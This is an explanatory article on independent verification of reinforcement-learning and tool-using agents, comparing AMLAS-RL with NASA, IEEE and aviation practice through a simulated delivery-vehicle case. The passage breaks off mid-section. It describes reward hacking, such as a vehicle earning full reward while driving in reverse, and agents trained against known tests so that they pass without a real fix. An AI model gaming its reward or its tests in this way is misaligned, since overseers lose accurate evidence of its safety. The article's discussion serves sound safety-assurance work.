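# Independent Verification and Internal Testing of Learned Agents

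## Learned agents and the two kinds of test

Independent verification means having a system checked by people who did not build it. Engineers have long used it for software whose failure could kill someone or lose a spacecraft, and some now apply it to learned agents. A learned agent chooses actions in sequence, and its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The development team trains the agent and tests it along the way. A separate verification team may then test the version the developers hand over.

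### What a learned agent is

Developers of a small wheeled robot that has to cross a warehouse could write its rules themselves, such as turning when a shelf is closer than half a metre. In reinforcement learning, they write a scoring rule instead. After every step the robot receives a number, called the reward, which might be positive when it has moved nearer to its destination and negative when it has hit something. A learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller, usually a neural network, to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. An untrained robot crashes constantly and needs very many attempts to improve, so developers usually train it in a simulator. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, point out that the real robot may need further training afterwards because the simulator differs from the real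 world.

A language model that uses tools is also a learned agent. Developers first train a neural network to continue text, then train it further, often using rewards, to carry out tasks. Software around the model lets it search the web, edit files or run commands. Suppose a user asks it to repair a booking website. The model opens a file, reads it, changes a line, runs the site's checks, reads the error message and tries something else. Each use of a tool is an action, and the result is part of the new situation.

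The rule, learned in training, by which an agent picks an action in each situation is its policy. In the simplest case Imrie and colleagues write it as

$$\pi : S \to \mathrm{Dist}(A)$$

where $S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of actions, and $\mathrm{Dist}(A)$ the set of probability distributions over those actions. In front of a given shelf, the robot's policy might put a probability of 0.9 on turning left and 0.1 on turning right, so the same situation need not produce the same action twice. A policy of this kind looks only at the present situation. Others also use some or all of what came before, as a language model does when its next action depends on the record of the session so far.

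A trial is one run of the agent from a starting situation to an end (many papers call it an episode). The robot's trial ends when it arrives, crashes or runs out of time. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a trial, on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s$ is the starting situation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all random outcomes.

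The agent's operating domain is the range of conditions in which people intend it to work. For the robot, this covers the layouts, floors and battery levels it may meet. For the language model, it covers the kinds of request it may receive and the computers it may reach. A safety requirement is a stated limit on the agent's behaviour, usually with a number, such as "the robot hits an obstacle in at most one trial in a thousand". The limit is meaningful only for a given operating domain, because a robot that meets it in an empty hall may break it in a crowded one.

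Developers can build a safety requirement into training. Some subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates the requirement. Others score violations separately and look for the policy that earns the most reward while its expected total violation score stays under a threshold. Neither technique guarantees that the agent will meet the requirement. A large enough gain in reward can outweigh a penalty, and an expected score is an average, so a policy can stay under the threshold overall and still fail often in a small, difficult part of the operating domain.

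### Why testing carries more weight here

Testing is one of several ways engineers check ordinary software. The 2004 edition of IEEE Standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005) lists it alongside analysis, evaluation, review, inspection and assessment. A reviewer of an ordinary program can, for example, find the line of code that opens a valve and work out when it will run.

The code that a reviewer can read for a learned agent describes the shape of a neural network and the procedure that trained it. The agent's behavior depends on the numbers that training produced, from thousands in a small controller to billions or more in a language model, and no single number stands for a rule such as "stop before a wall". Imrie and colleagues describe such policies as black boxes whose particular decisions people struggle to understand or justify. Reviewers can and should still inspect the reward, the simulator and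 the training records, but they mostly have to test the agent at the end of a narrow aisle to find out what it will do there.

Mathematical proof helps in some cases. Imrie and colleagues expect that most such proofs will need a simplified model of the system, and they advise engineers to check that the simplification keeps whatever matters. Learned agents are also harder to repair than conventional programs, which a programmer can fix by correcting a line. Developers often have to retrain a learned agent, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. If that happens, earlier test results no longer describe the agent.

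Ordinary software is also hard to check. IEEE acknowledges that software can encounter unlimited combinations of conditions, while verifiers have only a finite set of tests and other techniques. Verifiers of learned agents face the same problem, and reading an agent's code helps them much less.

Errors also build up over a sequence of actions. If a program that sorts photographs mislabels one, the next photograph arrives regardless. An agent's action changes the situation in which it must choose again. As a rough illustration, suppose that an agent chooses correctly 99% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that any one of them ruins the trial. It then completes about 90% of trials that take ten steps, and

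$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of those that take a hundred. Real agents break both assumptions. They recover from some mistakes, which makes the estimate too gloomy. They also stray, after a mistake, into situations that they seldom met in training, where the next mistake is likelier. A language model that picks the wrong folder at step three can do everything correctly from there on and still overwrite somebody's files. Imrie and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge safety over the sequence of steps, since it is hard to define a "safe" action for each situation taken alone.

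Reward hacking occurs when the policy that earns the most reward behaves in ways that its developers did not want. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery vehicle that has learned to always drive in reverse. If the reward depends only on getting closer to the destination without hitting anything, the vehicle can earn the maximum reward while reversing all the way. Depending on how the vehicle carries its load, this could be dangerous.

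A high reward is therefore poor evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues recommend that developers use the reward to track whether the agent is learning, and measure its behaviour separately. But developers who did not think of reversing when they wrote the reward may well not think of it when they write the tests.

### The internal test plan and the verification plan

The internal test plan is the plan developers use to judge and compare the versions of an agent they train, and they know what it contains. It may call for general tests, which are trials drawn at random from the operating domain, or targeted tests, which start the agent in conditions where failure is likely or would have serious consequences. Developers often train several versions, sometimes with different rewards. They run each version through the plan, compare the results with the safety requirements and choose the best.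 If no version is good enough, they change the training or reconsider the requirements.

The verification team has its own verification plan, which it uses to find out if and when the developers' chosen version of the agent will fail in use. In the procedure that Imrie and colleagues set out, which adapts published guidance called AMLAS, the development team has no access to this plan while it builds the agent. Both teams work from the same safety requirements, so the developers know what standard the agent must reach, but not which situations the verifiers will put it in. The verifiers are supposed to look hard at unsafe situations, including any that might expose reward hacking, and to choose measurements that suit the problem.

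Verification, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, is defined by IEEE as gathering objective evidence on whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks whether the product solves the right problem and serves its intended use. If nobody wrote a requirement about the direction of travel, the reversing vehicle can pass verification on every count and still fail validation, because it spills what it was supposed to deliver. In practice the two overlap. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from the early 1990s on the Space Shuttle's software, reports that practitioners had stopped trying to sort their activities into the two. A verification team that looks for failures in use will also find gaps in the requirements, and it ought to report them.

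### Three kinds of independence

Many companies have their own testers who are not the programmers. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page on independent verification and validation, explains that the agency wants more independence than this because such testers belong to the team, the product is still partly theirs, and people find it hard to look for their own mistakes. IEEE divides the independence of outside checkers into three kinds, and NASA uses the same division in its standard.

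Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Similarly, a friend proofreading a letter can see a missing word that the writer's eye fills in. IEEE extends this independence to tools, which is important for learned agents because if the developers and verifiers use the same simulator, an error in it can hide the same failure from both. IEEE allows them to share a simulator when a separate one would cost too much, provided that the verifiers first test it for errors that could mask faults.

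Managerial independence means that the verifiers belong to a different organisation from the project's developers and managers. The verifiers choose what, how and when to test, and they report their findings without needing the developers' permission. A restaurant inspector from the local council has this kind of independence, because the chef does not choose which refrigerator the inspector opens or approve the report.

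Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the verifiers' budget. A house surveyor has this kind of independence from the seller when the buyer pays for the survey. If the seller paid, the seller could stop the money when the surveyor came to a problem, such as damp in the cellar.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. At the time of the Shuttle study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, so it was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme office partly funded this work, so the National Academies did not count the safety and quality office as financially independent.

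IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each kind they preserve:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the firm managing the whole development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
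| Internal | The developer's own company, preferably with other staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

These grades involve judgement. The National Academies rated the modified arrangement lower than IEEE did, because its verifiers and developers take direction and money from the same organisation. IEEE also uses "embedded" to refer to the developer's own staff, whereas an embedded evaluator at an AI company is an outsider with access close to an employee's.

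The definitions come from an edition that IEEE has since replaced. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

### Two directions of separation

A team can be independent in all three ways without anyone having decided whether the developers may see the verifiers' tests, or whether the verifiers may see how the developers built the agent. People often treat these two questions as one.

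NASA's standard lets information pass both ways between a project and its verifiers. The verifiers negotiate their plan with the project, and the project's managers and engineers may monitor it. The verifiers also study the project's documents from early in development and take part in its reviews. Imrie and colleagues' rule keeps the verification plan from the developers but leaves open how much the verifiers may learn about the training.

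In a school examination, whether the paper is kept secret from the pupils is a separate question from whether the examiners are independent of the school. Examiners who have sat in on every lesson may have picked up the teacher's blind spots, even if they keep the paper secret so that the pupils cannot rehearse the answers. Examiners from outside the school bring a fresh view, but if they publish the paper a month ahead, the pupils can learn those particular answers and little else.

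Hiding the test plan from developers and keeping verifiers away from development also serve different purposes. Developers who know a test can train the agent until it passes, perhaps without fixing the underlying weakness, and hiding the plan is meant to prevent that. Keeping verifiers away from development protects their fresh view of the problem, but it also withholds information that could help them find flaws. For example, a verifier who has read the reward might notice at once that it contains nothing about reversing. The National Academies also relay the US Air Force's experience that findings took longer to reach developers the farther verifiers were from the daily work. The evidence on the two practices differs too.

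## What assurance guidance asks of developers and verifiers

The rule that developers must not see the verification plan goes back to the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS describes six stages of work that run alongside the development of a machine-learning component. The first stage defines what the component must do to be safe, and the last installs it in a larger system. The guidance has no legal force of its own. It can still be downloaded from the university's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page.

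Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. Together these arguments form a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, such as street photographs on which people have marked the pedestrians. AMLAS-RL, by Imrie and colleagues (2025), adapts the guidance to agents that learn by reinforcement.

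### Three sets of data

AMLAS uses a self-driving car's pedestrian detector as one example. The engineers first require that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. They then turn this into a measurable requirement for the network. Every box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. They also require robustness, such as detecting people whatever their pose.

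From these safety requirements the engineers derive requirements on the data. The data must resemble what the component will meet in use (relevance), cover the range of conditions there (completeness), carry correct labels (accuracy) and contain enough of each kind of case (balance). They then assemble three separate sets:

- Development data, on which the developers train the network.
- Internal test data, on which the developers compare the candidate networks. They may not train on it, because a network can do well on pictures it has already met and badly on new ones.
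- Verification data, which nobody applies to the network until the developers consider it fit for release.

Completeness is harder than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues take a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes and must cope with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. The number of combinations is

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

and a large collection of photographs can still lack a 40 mph sign, half hidden, in light rain, early in the morning. Data that represent normal driving will contain very few of the worst combinations. Their example is a car using its high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. This could happen inside the car's operating domain, so the component has to cope with it, and they want the verification data to concentrate on cases like it.

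### Why developers do not see the verification data

Hawkins and colleagues hide the verification data from developers because they expect developers who can see it to work around particular samples instead of dealing with the whole class of failure. Suppose the data include a photograph of a child half hidden by a bus in heavy rain, and the network misses the child. Developers who have the photograph can add it to the training data and retrain until the network finds that child, but the network may still miss other half-hidden children.

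They also think the two jobs need different mindsets. A developer collects data to help make a good model, while a verifier collects data to test the model "to breaking point" and looks for realistic ways it could fail in use. A person who has spent months on the first job may find it hard to switch to the second.

The argument about samples is most convincing when the test is a fixed list. It is weaker when developers learn only what kind of condition the verifiers have in mind. If somebody told them to expect half-hidden children in rain, they could collect hundreds of such photographs, and the network might really improve on all such cases. But the developers would have less time for conditions that nobody had mentioned, and the network's performance on those would suffer. Hiding the data therefore protects the verifiers' result as an estimate of how the network handles difficult cases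 in general, but it also withholds information that could have made the network better at some of them.

### From data sets to plans

An agent's actions change what it encounters next, so a fixed set of photographs is unsuitable. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the three data sets with three plans.

The training plan describes how the agent will learn, including the choice of simulator, how trials run and end, and how the developers will record progress. The other two plans are the internal test plan and the verification plan. In the verification plan, the verification team uses the data requirements to define how the agent should behave.

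The four requirements on data still apply, but with new meanings. The simulator must reproduce the real world's dynamics, such as the grip of a wheel (accuracy), and cover the operating domain (completeness). The inputs it generates must match those the deployed agent will receive (relevance). Training must make the agent explore and, where appropriate, return to situations it has already met (balance).

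The two test plans compare as follows, with details from AMLAS where the adaptation takes them over:

| | Internal test plan | Verification plan |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The development team | A verification team independent of the developers |
| What the author knows | The requirements, the reward and the history of training | The safety requirements and data requirements |
| When the team uses it | During development, on every candidate version | After the developers have chosen a version |
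| Aim | To compare versions, choose one and improve it | To find if and when the agent fails in use, testing it "to breaking point" |
| Conditions | Mostly normal operation; targeted tests are optional | Hard combinations inside the operating domain, often alongside random trials |
| Who sees it | The developers | The verifiers, and not the developers while they build the agent |
| What follows a failure | The developers retrain or choose another version; if none passes, they return to an earlier stage | The project returns to an earlier stage and reconsiders the plans or the requirements |

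Developers and verifiers may both use random and targeted trials. The difference is who chooses the targets, and that can change the verdict. In an example from Imrie and colleagues, a simulated delivery vehicle passed its developers' random trials but missed two requirements when the verifiers started it close to an obstacle.

The verifiers and developers write their plans at the same stage, before anyone has trained the agent. This keeps the verifiers from building their plan around what the agent happens to do well, but it also means they cannot plan tests for its particular behaviors, which do not exist yet. A verifier who later sees the robot creep backwards down an aisle has good reason to test something that is not in the plan.

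AMLAS partly allows for this. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. It performs safely at all but three of the values the verifiers try. The verifiers may then need to collect more data around those three points to learn exactly which conditions cause the violation.

### What each team can see

AMLAS-RL bars developers from seeing the verification plan while they build the agent, but it does not keep information about the training from the verifiers. Imrie and colleagues list the safety requirements, the verification plan and the trained model as the inputs to verification. The list omits the reward and the development log, but it is abridged and does not forbid verifiers from seeing them. A verification team could follow AMLAS-RL whether it had seen only the finished agent or had read every training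 record.

The two teams are also less independent than the word suggests, because both work from the same description of the operating domain and the same data requirements. If these omit a condition, both plans may omit it. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model by the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure, which was meant for both sexes but trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. They conclude that the data requirements should have specified a balance between the sexes. If verifiers had gathered secret data from the same hospitals to the same requirements, they would probably have tested the model mostly on men as well.

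The verification plan also stays secret for only a limited time. Imrie and colleagues advise the project to re-evaluate all three plans after a failed verification. The developers need to know what went wrong to repair it, but learning that the vehicle failed near obstacles reveals part of the verification plan. If the verifiers then run the same trials on the retrained vehicle, a pass is weaker evidence because the trials are no longer hidden. How quickly a hidden test loses its value with repeated use is a statistical question. In practice, verifiers can keep some conditions in reserve or write new ones for each round.

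### How much independence is enough

Hawkins and colleagues mark requirements with "shall" and use notes only to explain. They require verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development. The project must also log what it did to verify the model, including how it kept the verification data from the developers. That log goes into the safety case as evidence of independence, so an outside reader can ask to see it.

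Assurance guidance does not require a separate verification team in every case. Note 31 in Hawkins and colleagues reads: "Independence should be proportionate to the criticality of the ML model." According to the note, projects can vary how independent the data sets are, for instance by compiling them from one or more hospitals. Further independence between developers and verifiers, at the team or organisation level, "may be necessary". For a tool that sorts holiday photographs, one engineer testing another's work could be enough, while a tool that reads cancer scans might need verifiers from another organisation and scans from another hospital.

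AMLAS-RL assigns the verification plan to an independent team without repeating this qualification. But Imrie and colleagues refer readers to AMLAS for the full details, so it is reasonable to think they intend the independent team for systems that can do harm, not for every learned agent.

Older safety standards provide a scale, which Note 31 does not. DO-178C, the standard for software on board civil aircraft, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. At level A, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. The figures are 69 and 18 at level B, 62 and 5 at level C, and 26 and 2 at level D. Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, though the two people can work for the same company and see each other's documents.

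ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, similarly sets levels of independence for its reviews, audits and assessments. As the possible harm grows, the reviewer must be a different person from the author, then someone from a different team, and then from a different department or organisation.

A NASA project that wants to relax the requirement for independent verification must satisfy the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance. NASA explains that the chief can weigh the project's reasons against the risk from an agency-wide perspective.

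### Older practice puts verifiers closer to the work

NASA established its independent verification and validation facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the facility's staff examine a project's concept documents, requirements, test documentation, design, implementation, and material for operations and maintenance. They therefore review the developers' own tests, a task that AMLAS-RL does not give its verifiers. A verifier who reads the internal test plan can notice that every trial starts in the middle of an empty floor and tell the developers before they waste a month on it.

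NASA justifies the expense by its experience. Its best engineers had worked on the software for the Shuttle and the International Space Station, yet people still found problems well into operations. New methods and perspectives revealed issues that could have endangered the crew. This supports bringing in new people, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from their independence and how much from additional work that the original engineers might also have done, given the time and the new tools.

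Financial independence, meaning a budget outside the project's control, protects verifiers from the project's manager but not from the people who set the whole agency's budget. The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025) reported that the president's budget request for fiscal 2026 would reduce the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, and that members of Congress from West Virginia were trying to prevent this. A year later the facility was recruiting, and had hired 51 new employees by a swearing-in ceremony in August, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026).

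Older practice values contact between developers and verifiers, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden plan. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the source of the National Academies' chapter on the Shuttle, attributes the greatest value of verification to the interaction between the two teams, because constant feedback builds quality in from the start. It also describes how the US Navy had one of its laboratories develop software for Trident submarines and another verify it, with separate management, funding and engineers. Even in such arrangements, the two sides typically work closely together so that findings reach the developers quickly.

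In *The Value of an Agile Approach to Independent Verification and Validation*, Smith (2024) recommends that verifiers attend the meetings at which developers plan their next 10 to 12 weeks, and report their findings in time for the next such meeting. Many government projects now write software in short cycles, so findings delivered at formal reviews, which may be years apart, arrive too late to be useful. Smith worked on verification at NASA before joining the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

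Smith has found that when verifiers work closely with a project, the office managing it receives a steady flow of findings and is tempted to tell the verifiers where to look next. Giving such direction breaks their managerial independence unless everyone agreed to it beforehand.

In his scheme, the verifiers see the developers' plans, but he does not ask the verifiers to hide their own plans. Hiding them is less necessary for conventional software, because a reviewer can read the code to see whether it works only for the tested case. The best reason to treat learned agents differently is that training one against a known test may produce a pass that no one inspecting the network can distinguish from a real repair.

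The Aerospace Corporation's *SA-11(3)*, a security control for spacecraft, calls for an independent agent to verify that developers have carried out their security and privacy test plans correctly, and to verify the evidence they produced. The project must give this agent enough information, or the authority to obtain it. This check can expose a developer who skipped a test or misreported its result. Because the agent writes no tests, the check is less likely to reveal a failure that none of the developers' planned tests could trigger.

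US defence law separates the people who run developmental and operational tests, but it does not keep the test plans secret from developers. In developmental testing, the office that manages a weapon's development and its contractors check whether the weapon meets its specification, and correct it where it does not. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for them. Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and Title 10 of the United States Code keeps the director out of developmental testing except to give advice. For major weapons, a contractor's employees may take part in operational tests only to the extent that they would help use or support the weapon in combat. The office that manages the development still drafts the master plan for both kinds of test, so a missile's designers may know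 in advance that its trial will take place in the desert in August.

### Machine-learning standards for aircraft and road vehicles

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards, are writing one for machine learning, though it does not yet cover agents that learn by reinforcement. They formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's first product, analysed why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards. Under those standards, engineers can trace each piece of source code to a requirement. According to the committee's slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they cannot directly do the same with the details of a learned model.

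The first issue of the joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard will be narrow. The draft presented in August 2025 covers only supervised learning, only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to level C. If the hazard assessment puts a function at level A or B, its developers cannot use the document. The committee set these limits out of caution about a new technology, and has left reinforcement learning for a second issue. Early experience with the standard will therefore come from functions where independence plays a small part in existing practice, since DO-178C requires independence for only five objectives at level C.

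Progress has been slow. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The same page gives a target of 30 June 2027 for a report identifying gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, which later work will have to fill.

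In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Specifications of this type rank below full international standards, but ISO can issue them sooner. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which was written for conventional electronics and software.

A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has published guidance for autonomous systems of any kind, including some advice on reinforcement learning. Its wording on separate tests is looser than York's. For learning from data sets, it says that people independent of the developers "may" use a separate set for assurance, and that this set may overlap with the developers' data. Under AMLAS, an overlap would defeat the purpose of a separate set, because the developers would already have seen the shared samples.

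### Expert judgement and the evidence behind it

These documents record what experienced engineers think a careful project should do, but none of them measures how many faults a separate team finds that the developers would have missed. The Safety Critical Systems Club's working group had applied its objectives on several projects by 2022, but still judged that they had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, and did not regard them as "proven through use". For the first version of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues had comments from a dozen reviewers in industry, government and universities, but were still planning to try out the process on case studies in the following months.

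Long use gives the older practices some support, mostly in the form of testimony. Representatives of the US Air Force told the National Research Council's committee that independent verifiers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. The representatives also believed that developers worked more carefully when they knew a capable team would examine the result. Both claims are plausible, and counting the verifiers' findings would not measure the second benefit, because it consists of faults that never arise. But the committee's chapter does not compare these projects with ones that spent the same money on more testing by the developers, which is the comparison a manager would want when deciding whether to pay for a second team.

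## A worked case: the delivery vehicle that passed its developers' tests

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle passed its developers' random trials but missed two of its three safety requirements when the verifiers started it close to an obstacle. Both teams' published test results only partly support this verdict.

### The vehicle and its requirements

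The vehicle carries goods across a floor to a destination. It steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, each between −1 and 1, where a negative speed turns the wheel backwards. The floor has one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. Hitting the obstacle ends the mission. The vehicle can drive through an unsafe zone, but time spent there may damage the goods, for instance through radiation or magnetism. The vehicle, destination, obstacle and zones start each mission in random positions.

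The vehicle has three sets of 16 range sensors, one set each for detecting the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. The sensors in each set are spaced 22.5 degrees apart, and the vehicle's policy receives all 48 readings at every timestep. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so it has 250 timesteps to arrive. The readings do not include the remaining energy.

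The three safety requirements are:

- The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps of a mission in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The limit of 20 timesteps comes from a hazard and operability study, in which engineers work through the ways a system could depart from its intended behaviour. The engineers judged that a total of about 20 timesteps in the zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The limit on collisions protects staff, who are at risk when they retrieve a damaged vehicle.

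The simulator comes from Peking University. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a collection of tasks for agents that must pursue a goal and respect safety limits. The vehicle's task closely resembles a standard one described on the *Goal* page of the simulator's documentation. That task has eight hazards, one vase, 48 sensor readings and a square floor 3 units wide. The simulator's car also fits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes it as having two independently driven wheels and commands from −1 to 1. Imrie and colleagues do not name their task, so the match is an inference, though one of their tables calls the obstacle a "vase".

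They say that the simulator can capture the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This assumption is reasonable for an invented vehicle but would be doubtful for a real one. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, for example, each set of sensors detects one class of object and ignores all others, so an obstacle never hides the unsafe zone behind it. A laser scanner on a real warehouse robot cannot detect what is behind an obstacle in this way.

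### How the developers trained it

The developers trained the vehicle for 500 trials, each with a new random layout. A trial ended when the vehicle arrived, hit the obstacle or reached 500 timesteps. That limit is twice as long as the vehicle's energy lasts in use. The developers allowed the extra time to encourage exploration.

The developers used deep deterministic policy gradient, which suits actions that vary continuously, such as wheel speeds. It trains two neural networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow if the vehicle takes a given action in a given situation. The actor sets the wheel speeds, and the learning algorithm adjusts it towards speeds that the critic predicts will bring more reward. After training, the actor alone controls the vehicle.

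The intended reward at timestep $t$ is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the destination, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $c_t$ is a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for hitting the obstacle. The published formula has a minus sign in front of both penalties as well as in front of $c_t$, which would pay the vehicle to crash. Successes rose much faster than collisions during training, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the code. In the simulator's standard version, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* notes, the agent pays nothing for hitting the vase. If the York researchers began from that version, they had to add the larger penalty.

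Some of the vehicle's likely habits follow from this formula. If the distance terms are added up over a trial, all but the first and last distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

Apart from the discount on later rewards, the reward for a given approach to the destination is the same whether the vehicle travels quickly or slowly, forwards or in reverse. There is no penalty for running out of energy. The penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, so a vehicle caught between the obstacle and a zone does better to drive through the zone.

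### What the two teams found

The developers' internal test plan was to run 1,000 trials with random layouts, average the results, and compare them with the requirements. They had one trained vehicle to test, it passed, and they handed it over.

The verification team ran 500 random trials of its own, then 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The simulator counts a collision at 0.1 metres, so the vehicle started these trials only 0.1 to 0.2 metres from a collision. The team used a further 5,000 trials to build a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

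| Test | Trials | Reached the destination | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | at least 60% | at most 20, per mission | at most 10% |
| Internal test, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Verification, model checking | 5,000 to build the model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

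Imrie and colleagues conclude from the third row of results that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle.

The vehicle spent about 50% more time in unsafe zones in the targeted trials than in the developers' own, though it did not crash more often. It may have swerved into a zone to avoid the obstacle, as the penalties would encourage it to do. Recordings of the trials could confirm this, but the published averages cannot.

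The developers' results also contain a larger problem than either team's verdict suggests. A test mission ends with an arrival, a collision or an empty battery, so subtracting the arrival and collision rates from 100% shows that the vehicle ran out of energy in about 32% of the internal trials. Successful missions finished with 161 units of energy on average, which means they took about 89 of the 250 available timesteps. Many of the stranded vehicles were therefore probably stuck or circling, not just slow. The first requirement allows up to 40% of missions to end without an arrival, but anyone who read the internal results closely could still have asked why so many vehicles ran out of energy.

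### Model checking, step by step

Model checking is a way of calculating whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. The verifiers could not apply it directly to the vehicle because its 48 continuous readings allow too many situations. They first built a simpler model called a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others.

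They described each moment of a mission by four things:

- whether the vehicle was travelling outside the unsafe zones, travelling inside one, had crashed or had arrived
- how much energy it had left
- its distance from the obstacle
- its distance from the unsafe zones

They then estimated the probabilities by counting. Suppose that during the 5,000 trials the vehicle was 200 times in a state where it was outside the zones, had 120 units of energy and was within a certain distance of the obstacle and the nearest zone. If the next state was outside the zones 150 times, inside a zone 48 times and a collision twice, the estimated probabilities are 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01.

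Next they wrote the requirements in a formal language for statements about probability, such as "the chance of eventually reaching the destination is at least 0.6", and gave these to a program called PRISM. The calculation behind such a statement is simple. Let $x(s)$ be the chance of eventually arriving from state $s$. It is 1 if the vehicle has arrived and 0 if it has crashed or run out of energy. For every other state,

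$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, x(s')$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the chances of arriving from the three next states in the example are 0.7, 0.5 and 0, the chance from the present state is $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.24 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.645$.

The published equations contain a slip. The state definitions number a collision 2 and an arrival 3, but the properties for PRISM swap them. As printed, the properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to arrive in at most 10%. The results of 60.4% and 5.8% make sense only with the intended meaning, so the authors probably checked the right properties and printed the wrong state numbers.

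The model's figures are close to those from the random trials, which Imrie and colleagues treat as agreement that the vehicle complies. But a model estimated from trials is bound to resemble them. Energy falls by one at each timestep, so no trial can visit the same state twice. Write $n(s)$ for the number of the 5,000 trials that passed through state $s$, and $n(s,s')$ for the number that went from $s$ to $s'$. If the model starts from the same mix of states as the trials, its probability of reaching a later state $s'$ is

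$$\sum_{s} \frac{n(s)}{5000} \times \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)} = \frac{n(s')}{5000}$$

This is the share of the recorded trials that reached $s'$. The model's 60.4% would then simply be 3,020 arrivals out of 5,000 trials, though the two could differ a little if the verifiers grouped several energy levels into one state. Either way, the 5,000 trials are useful as a larger sample, but turning them into a model adds little independent support for the overall figures.

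Such a model is more useful for questions about the middle of a mission. Imrie and colleagues suggest that it could show, for example, that the vehicle tends to stay close to objects along a certain route. The choice of states matters for these questions, and the states in this model leave out the distance to the destination. A vehicle about to arrive can therefore be in the same state as one with the whole floor to cross, and the model gives both the same chance of success.

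### Did the vehicle pass, and did it fail?

The developers counted 602 arrivals in 1,000 missions, two more than they needed. Another 1,000 random layouts might have given 590 or 615. The requirement concerns the vehicle's true arrival rate, which is the share of missions in which it would arrive if the team could run an unlimited number.

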